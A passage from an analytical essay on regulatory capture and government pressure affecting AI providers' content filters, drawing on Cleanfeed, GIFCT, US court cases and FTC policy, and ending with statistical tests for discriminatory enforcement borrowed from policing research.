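If the interest is the provider's own, no separate body plays the role of Congress. The company can legally reward helpful staff with salary, promotion and shares, so very little value is lost and k is close to 1. The $10 million stake from the earlier example now requires rewards and penalties of $10 million instead of $3 million, and the company that would have to supply them is also the one that gains from the favour. Pressure for honesty therefore has to come from outside. Even an outside auditor has a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays it, though an experiment with auditors' pay in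 India reduced this problem.

Providers, unlike regulators, risk losing customers when they block too much. Axios reported that some of Claude's business users wanted to rely on it less, partly because of its safeguards, which suggests that false positives cost Anthropic money. A self-serving block is therefore most likely where it loses little revenue, such as when it mainly affects rivals or people who don't pay. The risk of losing customers over false positives also doesn't stop a provider from filtering too leniently. A provider could quietly ignore a large client's harmful use, which would also be capture.

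### What would count as proof

Someone can benefit from a rule without having arranged it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people allege capture far more often than they show it. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the Commission to adopt the railroads' view as it aged. The letter shows only what one interested person predicted, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence of capture.

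Carpenter and Moss also quote the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. This is a serious problem for Stigler's method, which infers a rule's purpose from its effects, and also a problem for the table above if anyone reads it as a list of parties suspected of capture.

They would require three things from anyone who claims that capture has occurred:

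- an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards a special one
- action and intent by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

For a filter, the account of the public interest might be the provider's stated purpose and the error rates it considers acceptable. Dated copies of the rules and thresholds, or repeated tests with the same requests, could show a shift. Intent is the hardest to establish, because the evidence is usually in private messages and meetings that outsiders learn about only through a leak, a lawsuit or a cooperative provider.

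Neither the xAI case nor the Anthropic case has been shown to be capture. The February 2025 change to Grok's instructions plainly favored the interests of Musk and Trump, but there is no public evidence that either man asked for it. There is some evidence that Anthropic's limit on frontier AI work has a commercial aim, but nobody has shown that the limit leaves the public worse off.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real capture, since they think false diagnoses are more common. The standard may miss more capture with AI filters, because companies don't have to open their files as US agencies often do. A fair compromise is to request records when there is a plausible motive and an unexplained change, but to allege capture only when there is evidence of intent.

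They also distinguish weak capture, in which a regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the regulation. A filter that blocks help with pathogens, but whose exemptions give some laboratories an unfair advantage, is probably weak capture at most. The remedy is to keep the block and change the exemptions.

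### Four tests from earlier filters

Centralized filters existed long before language models. In 2004 BT, Britain's largest internet provider, introduced a system usually known as Cleanfeed to block images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that gets most of its money from internet companies, supplied the list of pages to block. Routers picked out traffic to any server that hosted a listed page and sent it to a second machine, which checked whether the requested page was on the list. Other providers built similar systems, partly because ministers were threatening to legislate, and by the end of the decade nearly all home broadband in Britain used the list.

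There is no good evidence that a company or politician ever got the foundation to list pages for their own benefit, although the list looks like an easy target for capture. The foundation kept it secret for good reason, since a public list would be a directory of abuse. Some providers also showed an ordinary "page not found" error for blocked pages, so readers couldn't tell that anyone had blocked them. One likely reason for the lack of known abuse by companies or politicians is that the law defines the category narrowly and very few people dispute it. A business could gain little by stretching the category, so the stake, D, is small.

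The system could still make mistakes. On 5 December 2008 the foundation listed the Wikipedia article on *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German rock band Scorpions, because the original cover showed a naked child. Several large providers began sending all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few machines, which made a large part of Britain appear to be using a handful of IP addresses. Because Wikipedia relied on these addresses to stop vandals, many people in Britain without accounts couldn't edit.

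Four days later the foundation took the page off its list. It still considered the image potentially illegal, but noted how long it had existed and how widely available it was. Nobody stood to gain from the block, so this was an error, not capture. The block came to light quickly because it had a technical side effect on a famous site whose volunteers knew how to investigate. The owner of a small website might have noticed only a drop in visitors.

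In 2011, Hollywood studios asked the High Court in London to make BT use the Cleanfeed technology to block Newzbin2. The studios had already won a case against Newzbin, a site that helped its members find pirated films, but it had reappeared abroad under the new name. BT opposed the request. The court ruled for the studios in July and issued the order in October.

The situation resembles the capture Stigler described. The studios had a great deal to gain and could afford lawyers, and the block was cheap because BT already owned the filtering system. British courts later ordered blocks on other copyright sites, including The Pirate Bay in 2012, and then on sites selling counterfeit goods. None of this changed the foundation's list of abuse images, but the studios had gained the use of the system that enforced it.

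It is still doubtful that this was capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The studios' action and intent are on the public record, but Parliament had given courts the power to make such orders, BT had a chance to argue against this one, and the site existed largely to help people break the law. Someone who thinks British copyright law is too strict may blame a captured legislature, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The case does show that a blocking system attracts new uses once it exists. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled, in a trade mark case, that the rights holder must normally pay the internet provider's cost of complying with such an order. Rights holders therefore have to weigh each request against that cost, though it is small for a film studio.

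The database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism shows how a shared filter can become lopsided without any sign of a bribe. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the database in 2016 and founded the forum in 2017. When a member finds terrorist material, it adds a digital fingerprint of the material to the database, and other members can search their own services for matches. Each member decides what to do with a match, but an error in a shared database can still spread to many services because companies may remove matches without reviewing them themselves.

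The companies needed a definition of terrorism they could all accept, and at first they relied mostly on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list. The terrorist groups on that list were overwhelmingly al-Qaeda, Islamic State, the Taliban and their affiliates, so the database covered Islamist violence much better than far-right violence. After a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, the forum created a procedure for sharing fingerprints of attack footage regardless of the attacker's ideology. In 2021 it announced a wider definition that included attackers' manifestos.

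The companies had their own reasons for joining, including heading off stricter laws in Europe, but little suggests that any of them wanted far-right material left out. They had adopted a list that governments wrote for another purpose, which looks more like capture through a shared outlook than a purchased favour. The case is also hard to judge from outside because neither the public nor the people whose posts are removed can inspect the fingerprints.

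### Studies of capture in AI policy

Research on capture in AI has mostly been about how companies influence governments. In early 2024, before most current AI rules took effect, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The experts named agenda-setting as an important kind of influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence through academics in 10, and control over information in 9.

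Most of the experts Wei and colleagues questioned did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Their main fear was that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the form of capture Stigler would have expected, and one of those three thought training a leading model already cost so much that regulation would add little. Wei and colleagues showed the experts a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which may have affected the answers. The counts are a guide to what informed people worried about at the time.

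In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups and looked for them in 100 news articles. They chose 25 articles at random from their own collection and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances, and 11 of the Reuters articles contained none. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

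The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection and 3% of those from Reuters. The revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The researchers had selected the articles in their own collection for dealing with capture, so the gap is expected, and the combined total does not measure how common capture is.

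The mechanisms were also hard to recognise. Two people read each article separately, and at first they listed exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any instance they couldn't agree on. Some of the categories are very broad. One is disregarding existing laws, but a company can break a privacy law without influencing a regulator. Birhane and colleagues call the extent of capture an emergency, but they acknowledge that their study doesn't measure how much capture there is or how it affects regulation.

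Neither study examined what the companies' own filters block. Doing so would require dated versions of a provider's rules and a record of who asked for each change. Providers publish some of their rules, but none has published such a record, if any keeps one.

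## Government pressure on AI outputs and the legal limits on it

Governments have stronger ways to influence a filter than any company or campaign group. They can refuse to buy from a provider, sue it, keep its models off the market or order it to block a subject. They may have good reasons for doing so, such as preventing attacks on hospitals or power grids. Officials' actions are usually on the public record, but outsiders often have to guess how those actions affected a model's answers.

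### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) justifies the order on the grounds that ideology makes answers less accurate. It cites, for example, a model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. If that is accurate, the model treated races unequally and the government had a fair complaint.

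The order itself is politically one-sided, though. It condemns diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, and its list of objectionable concepts includes systemic racism and unconscious bias but no conservative concepts. A vendor can guess from this that a liberal slant is more likely than a conservative one to lose it a contract. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking the rules must also pay the cost of decommissioning its model.

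In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, the White House budget director, turned the order into instructions for agencies. They must ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model and its testing, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the two principles. They may also ask for system instructions, the kinds of output that safety filters restrict, and any changes made to satisfy another government. An assessor would want all of this, but vendors give it to the agency, not the public. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

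These demands are fairly mild. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance mainly requires information and bans no particular model. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objected that vendors could assess their own models and that agencies had to change existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok also wrote that by March 2026 the government had taken no action over Grok, despite civil society groups' complaints that its answers were neither objective nor neutral. If the government later punishes another company for similar answers, that would be good evidence of discriminatory enforcement.

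Nobody has shown that the order changed any model's outputs. It may have, because a company that adjusts a model for the government will often find it cheaper to sell the same version to everyone. The order would then affect ordinary users, even though the White House wrote in it that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

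Governments can also press a provider to loosen restrictions on its model. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Talks failed, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, no US company had publicly received this label before. CGTN also quoted the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as arguing that control of military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, not to a technology company.

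Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the Pentagon relied on two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The courts have so far disagreed.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | 26 March: court suspends the designation | 8 April: court refuses to suspend it |
| Main ruling | August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
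| Next step at the time | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic considering further review |

The San Francisco court found that the government retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment and punished it without the process the Fifth Amendment requires. The court did not accept that officials really feared sabotage. Officials had raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and they kept pursuing a contract with the company right after blacklisting it.

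Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority of an appeals court in Washington found the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk. The court had already been reluctant to intervene in April. MeriTalk quotes its reasoning that financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military purchasing "during an active military conflict".

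A lawyer who argued against the designation in May, quoted in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), said that if Claude didn't meet its needs, the government could simply not buy it. This argument is strong for the Pentagon's own purchases but weaker for contractors, who might build Claude into a weapon system without the Pentagon choosing it. However, the Justice Department made concessions that undercut the security case. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department told the San Francisco court that the designation at issue there would let a contractor use Claude to write software for a military national security system, which is odd if the government fears sabotage.

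The designations and the failed negotiations are facts, but the claim that officials meant to punish Anthropic is an inference. One court drew that inference from the evidence, while the other upheld the designation without needing to draw it. Anthropic sued, but a company that depended more on military sales might have quietly dropped its limits.

### The FTC and "suppressed accuracy"

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed a policy on AI companies that slant their models' answers. Its argument has five steps:

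1. AI companies promise, openly or by implication, that their models will try to give users accurate answers to what they ask.
2. Consumers reasonably believe this.
3. A company that secretly steers its model towards some other goal therefore deceives them, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids.
4. The company can avoid liability by disclosing the goal, but only if the disclosure is prominent enough to change what people expect.
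5. Obeying a state law is no excuse, and federal law overrides a state law that requires deception.

Unintended errors in a model's output don't count. The FTC's main target among state laws is Colorado's AI Act, which it thinks could push companies to alter answers to avoid liability for discrimination. The FTC (2026) cited consumers' expectations of objectivity and accuracy as its reason, though its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also spoke of advancing the president's goal of American dominance in AI.

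This argument is partly sound, because a provider that advertises neutral answers and secretly slants them is deceiving its customers, whatever the slant. Covington's blog Inside Privacy (2026) lists changes made under political or public pressure among the conduct that worried the FTC, so the theory could apply to a filter that a government had captured. The theory might also have applied to Anthropic's hidden limit on AI development work, which the company had disclosed only deep in its system card. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

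The theory also covers only false claims about models, not false claims by them, as Moriarty (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. A company could sell an openly left-wing chatbot. But the FTC says almost every company implies that its model is free of ideology, so a company that says nothing on the subject could still be liable. Moriarty notes that the FTC itself refused to treat pure silence as deception in an earlier case, *International Harvester*, because the idea would have had practically no limits.

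The most detailed opposition came from Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups that asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that companies have no neutral model to distort, because training a usable model always involves choosing which answers are better. They also ask what people would think if an agency ordered newspapers to change how they edit or print a prominent warning about their ideology. The FTC cited no survey of what consumers expect, and its own footnotes show xAI advertising unfiltered answers and Anthropic advertising safe ones. This last point is less persuasive than the others, because customers can know that two companies make different promises and still be unable to detect a secret slant.

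The FTC's proposal drew objections from left and right. Free Press, in *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026), called it an attempt to police speech the administration dislikes. The libertarian Cato Institute shared the FTC's worry about state laws but urged it to show restraint with its own powers. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, noted that all but one of the FTC's examples of distortion were hypothetical.

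The FTC stopped taking comments on its proposed policy statement on 31 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the agency as still processing those comments. No final version had appeared by early December. A final version would not be binding like a law, but companies could learn from it which answers might bring an investigation. Nobody has yet traced a change in a model to the proposal.

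### Control over release

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department was concerned about national security after Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity classifier. Export controls can also affect customers inside the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there can count as an export. A company with a public app can't easily check every user's nationality.

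The order's effect on the filter is clearer than in the other US cases. It led to the stricter cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic trained with officials, and both models were available again on 1 July. No public evidence shows that officials asked for anything beyond better cybersecurity. The order did hit a company that was already suing the government, which invites suspicion. If Anthropic is right that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, withdrawing two models was also a severe response. But officials who had just learned of a flaw in the safeguards of a very capable model might have done the same to any company.

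Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the United States now licenses advanced models in practice. An executive order in June disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. But companies have a strong reason to volunteer after seeing Anthropic lose two products for almost three weeks. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

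"De facto licensing" is an inference from these events, though a reasonable one. Public rules would make it easier to test, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials check only for dangerous abilities or whether they treat competing companies alike.

### China's tests before release

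China tells companies directly what their models must refuse. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit them from producing content that incites people to overthrow the state or harms its image. The government's stated aims include protecting national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

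A technical document from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, specified the tests. A national standard with similar requirements followed in 2025.

| Test in the 2024 document | Questions the company must prepare | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers across 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
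| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The third test limits false positives, and few Western providers have publicly set themselves such a limit. It covers subjects such as Chinese history, culture and the political system, so a company can't pass by refusing all political questions. The model still has to give acceptable answers, though. The listed risks include both political offences and ordinary harms such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a company uses the same procedure to suppress racist abuse and criticism of the Communist Party.

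The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that China's internet regulator was itself testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others with batches of questions, many about political subjects and President Xi Jinping. The requirement to censor is thus on the public record, but that it caused any particular refusal is still an inference. The inference is much weaker for American models. They refuse more often when asked to criticise restrictive governments, but the Oversight Board could not explain why.

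### Pressure without an order

Government pressure is informal when officials use threats, favours or requests, rather than a law or court order, to get a company to restrict speech. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that such answers might break the state's consumer protection law, and demanded internal records. He said he was protecting consumers from deception, but a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and he had the power to sue the companies.

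Later that year Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google to complain that its Gemma model had fabricated a sexual misconduct allegation against her. The complaint was serious because the allegation was false and damaging. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, and said it had never intended the model for consumers' factual questions. The letter and the removal are documented, and the timing suggests a connection, but Google might have done the same after a similar complaint from anyone with a large audience.

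### What US courts forbid

The Supreme Court dealt with informal pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions and that the police had the lists. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done about the lists, and one distributor stopped selling the listed books. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but the Court held that this was censorship because people don't lightly ignore an official's thinly veiled threats.

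*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the idea to pressure on a third party. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance in New York, had privately offered to go easy on the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials can criticise speech and try to persuade companies to drop it, but they can't use their official power to coerce those companies. Judges consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the company took the message as a threat. Bailey's letters come closer to coercion on these points than Blackburn's complaint, because a single senator can't prosecute or sue on the government's behalf.

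The three advocacy groups cite *Bantam Books* against the FTC's proposal, and the FTC's power to sue strengthens their argument. However, the Rhode Island commission in that case had named particular books, and distributors had withdrawn them. The FTC has not yet objected to any particular answer, so a court might consider a challenge premature.

Where the law allows a government to review speech in advance, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) limits how it can do so. Ronald Freedman, who ran a Baltimore cinema, showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction and set three requirements:

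- The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the law doesn't protect it.
- Any ban before a court has ruled must be brief and only keep things as they are.
- The court must decide promptly.

The June export-control order would do badly on this test. Anthropic's models came off the market before any court reviewed the order, and no court had to approve it. Congress has also exempted most export decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court. But *Freedman* applies to censorship of expression, and the government would argue that it was controlling a tool for breaking into computers, regardless of any ideas the tool might express.

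A case about encryption shows that this question is still open. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish encryption code, but the government required an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules violated *Freedman*. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place.

Governments have more freedom as buyers. Even the three advocacy groups accept that the "woke AI" order may well be lawful for models the government buys. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government can't use funding to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme. Under this rule, the government could probably require a neutral model for a tax office, but it probably couldn't require the vendor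 to change the version it sells to everyone else.

### Whether a model's answers are speech

These protections matter less if a model's answers aren't legally speech, and no US appeals court appears to have decided whether they are. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so a higher court never reviewed the question. The San Francisco ruling for Anthropic doesn't resolve it either, because a company can have a right to criticise the government whether or not its product's answers are speech.

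Treating a filter's settings as speech has more support. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court held that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show and how. Staff who write detailed rules on what a model may say make similar choices. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the decision, doubted whether the same protection applies when a company leaves an AI system to decide what counts as hateful. Many refusals are unintended results of training, so it's hard to see what opinion a company expresses through them.

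Protecting filters as speech could also leave users worse off. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), New York writers sued the Chinese search engine for hiding their articles about democracy in China, allegedly at the Chinese government's behest. A federal court dismissed the case because the First Amendment protected Baidu's choice of results. The same reasoning would let an AI provider refuse to mock a foreign ruler, even at that ruler's request.

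### Why plaintiffs struggle to prove pressure

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so a user who suspects official pressure has to sue the officials. *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it is to bring such a suit. Two states and five social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. They had thousands of pages of emails, some of them angry, and had won in two lower courts. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they couldn't sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. Each plaintiff had to connect a particular official's pressure on a particular platform to the removal of their own posts, and show that it would probably happen again. The connection was hard to show because the platforms had begun moderating such posts before most of the contacts and had their own reasons to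 continue.

AI users would find it even harder than social media users to prove that government pressure affected them. Suppose a provider refuses 10% of requests for protest flyers before officials complain and 15% afterwards. Even if the complaint caused the whole increase, two-thirds of the later refusals would have happened anyway, so an individual user probably can't show that the complaint caused theirs. Social media users can at least see that a platform has removed their post, but someone whose chatbot refuses to write a flyer rarely knows that it would have written one a month earlier.

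Even plaintiffs who prove that officials acted unlawfully may gain little. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that people can't claim damages from federal officials personally for retaliating against their speech. They can still seek a court order to stop the pressure, but they must prove that it will continue. State officials can be liable for damages, but the appeals court dismissed the NRA's claim against Vullo in 2025 because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

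The provider usually has the best evidence and the clearest injury, but it often depends on the government as a customer or regulator, which discourages it from suing. Anthropic did sue, but even with a public dispute and good lawyers it has won only one of its two cases. When the provider doesn't sue, other plaintiffs depend on leaks or on officials who take credit. In October 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced that Apple had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after the Justice Department demanded it. The stated reason was the agents' safety. The app's developer sued, and the announcement provided evidence that the government's demand caused the removal, which the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked.

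### The human rights test

International law gives a more general test, which doesn't depend on American ideas about editorial judgment. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to seek, receive and pass on information. A government that restricts it has to meet three conditions:

- **Legality:** a law sets out the restriction clearly enough for people to know what it forbids, and doesn't leave officials free to decide as they like.
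- **Necessity:** the restriction is needed for one of a few purposes, namely other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- **Proportionality:** it is the least intrusive measure that would work, and the harm it prevents justifies the speech it suppresses.

A narrow rule requiring filters to block instructions for making a pathogen more contagious could probably meet the conditions of legality, legitimate purpose and necessity. A rule against all questions about viruses would be harder to justify as necessary, because a narrower one would prevent nearly as much harm. A ban on mocking the head of state would fail because protecting leaders from criticism isn't a permitted purpose. China's requirement to uphold core socialist values is too vague to meet the legality condition. The American framework for early access to models also has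 a legality problem if it works as a licence, because companies and the public can't read the criteria.

The test works much better for judging restrictions than for stopping them. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that people could not rely on it directly in American courts. Companies aren't parties to it, though they are expected to respect human rights under the United Nations' principles on business. The Oversight Board already applies the test's three conditions to Meta's decisions. An AI provider could apply the same test to government requests and refuse those that fail, unless the law requires it to comply.

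## Testing whether enforcement is discriminatory

Even if a filter's rule is lawful, narrow and free of outside influence, the provider can enforce it more strictly against some people than others. Researchers have tried for decades to detect this in policing, where officers decide whom to stop, whom to search and what to write down. Most of their tests also work on filters, sometimes better than on police, but all of them can give misleading results.

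### Benchmarks and the choice of denominator

A benchmark test compares enforcement rates across groups, and the result depends on what the assessor divides by. In an invented example, two groups have 10,000 users each. Group A sends 100,000 requests, 2,000 of them about computer security, and gets 100 flags. Group B sends 200,000 requests, 8,000 of them about computer security, and gets 200 flags.

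| Denominator | Group A | Group B | Who seems worse treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 flag per 100 | 2 flags per 100 | B |
| Requests | 1 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 | Neither |
| Security questions | 5 per 100 | 2.5 per 100 | A |

A critic and a defender of this filter could each quote a true figure. If the filter covers only security, the last row is the best of the three because it compares people who do similar things. Even then, one group may ask riskier questions than the other.

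The problem is worse in policing, because police records list only the people officers stopped. Researchers have to estimate who else was on the road. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) lists some of the groups they have tried using for this estimate, such as local residents, licensed drivers, and drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes.

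*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal et al., 2025) has a much better denominator because it uses phone location data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida, which show how fast they drove whether or not the police stopped them. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33% more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers going at the same speed. The Becker Friedman Institute cautions that this may not hold outside Florida or for people who don't drive for Lyft. It is still some of the best recent evidence, because differences in speed can't explain the gap.

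An AI provider can make the same kind of comparison if it keeps the requests it didn't flag. An outside assessor usually has only the requests they sent themselves.

### The outcome test and its flaw

The economist Gary Becker proposed testing for discrimination by comparing hit rates, meaning how often decisions about each group turn out to be right. If searches of one group find contraband less often, officers are probably searching that group on weaker evidence. For a filter, the hit rate is the share of flagged requests that reviewers agree are harmful.

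Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, gave an economic argument for trusting this test. In their model, police want to find contraband and drivers decide whether to carry it. If searches of one group succeeded more often, police would search that group more and its members would carry less, until the hit rates were equal. A lasting difference would therefore suggest prejudice. Police in Maryland searched black drivers much more often than white drivers but found contraband at about the same rate in searches of both groups, so the data were consistent with no prejudice. Knowles and colleagues also pointed out that the test works even when researchers see only part of what the officer saw.

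Critics have objected that the model assumes drivers know how likely the police are to search them. Dharmapala and Ross, in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches: Additional Theory and Evidence*, extended the model to include offenders whom the police never see and offences of different severity. The same Maryland data were then consistent with either prejudice against black men or no prejudice. The model suits filters even less, since most users don't know how likely they are to be flagged and don't adjust their questions to avoid it.

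Without that model, the outcome test can indicate bias where there is none. Suppose a filter flags any request that is at least 50% likely to be harmful, whoever sends it. Half of group A's flagged requests are 90% likely to be harmful and half are 60% likely, while all of group B's are 60% likely. Reviewers will confirm 75% of A's flags and 60% of B's. The lower rate for B looks like bias against B, even though the filter applied the same threshold to both groups.

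Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. Discrimination shows up in borderline cases, but a hit rate also includes the obvious ones. This can also hide real bias. Suppose the filter flagged B's requests when they were at least 40% likely to be harmful, and half of the flagged requests were 40% likely to be harmful and half were 90% likely. B's hit rate would be 65%. A group whose flagged requests were all 60% likely to be harmful would have a hit rate of 60%, so B would seem to be treated favourably by comparison.

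Hit rates are especially misleading when harm is rare. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate ones, whichever group they come from. If one in 100,000 of A's requests is harmful, about 0.19% of the flags on A's requests will be correct. If two in 100,000 of B's are harmful, about 0.38% will be. B's hit rate is twice A's, even though the filter's error rates are the same for both groups.

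### Estimating the threshold itself

Simoiu and colleagues designed a threshold test to get round infra-marginality. It works as follows:

1. An officer estimates each stopped driver's chance of carrying contraband.
2. For each race in each police department, these chances form a curve with an average and a spread.
3. The officer searches everyone above a threshold, which may differ by race and department.
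4. The share of the curve above the threshold is the search rate, and the average chance among those drivers is the hit rate.
5. A computer finds the curves and thresholds that best reproduce the search and hit rates in the records.

Each race in each department has three unknowns (the average, the spread and the threshold) but only two observed rates, which many combinations of values would fit. Simoiu and colleagues narrowed these down by assuming that the average and the spread each combine one effect for race with one for the department. With 100 departments and four racial groups, this cuts the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606, which the 800 observed rates can determine.

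They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold for a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for black and white drivers are close, but by this estimate police searched black drivers on about half as much suspicion. In Raleigh, the two tests gave opposite results. Police there found contraband in 16% of searches of black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, which under the outcome test would suggest bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimated that police would search black drivers at a 6% chance of finding contraband and white drivers at 9%, which would suggest bias against black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think the likely reason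 for the difference is that stops of black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband. Such searches usually find contraband, so they raised the hit rate for black drivers. They acknowledge that they can't be certain which test is right about Raleigh.

*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) notes that the threshold test takes considerable statistical knowledge to use, which puts off people with less training. Its estimates also depend on the shape the researcher assumes for the curves.

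In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) offer an easier method. Their combined test suggests discrimination against a group only when police search its members more often and find contraband on them less often. They applied it to 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. The ordinary outcome test pointed to discrimination against white people in a third of the agencies, while the combined test found consistent evidence of discrimination against racial minorities. However, the combined test is often inconclusive, especially when the groups differ greatly in how often they offend.

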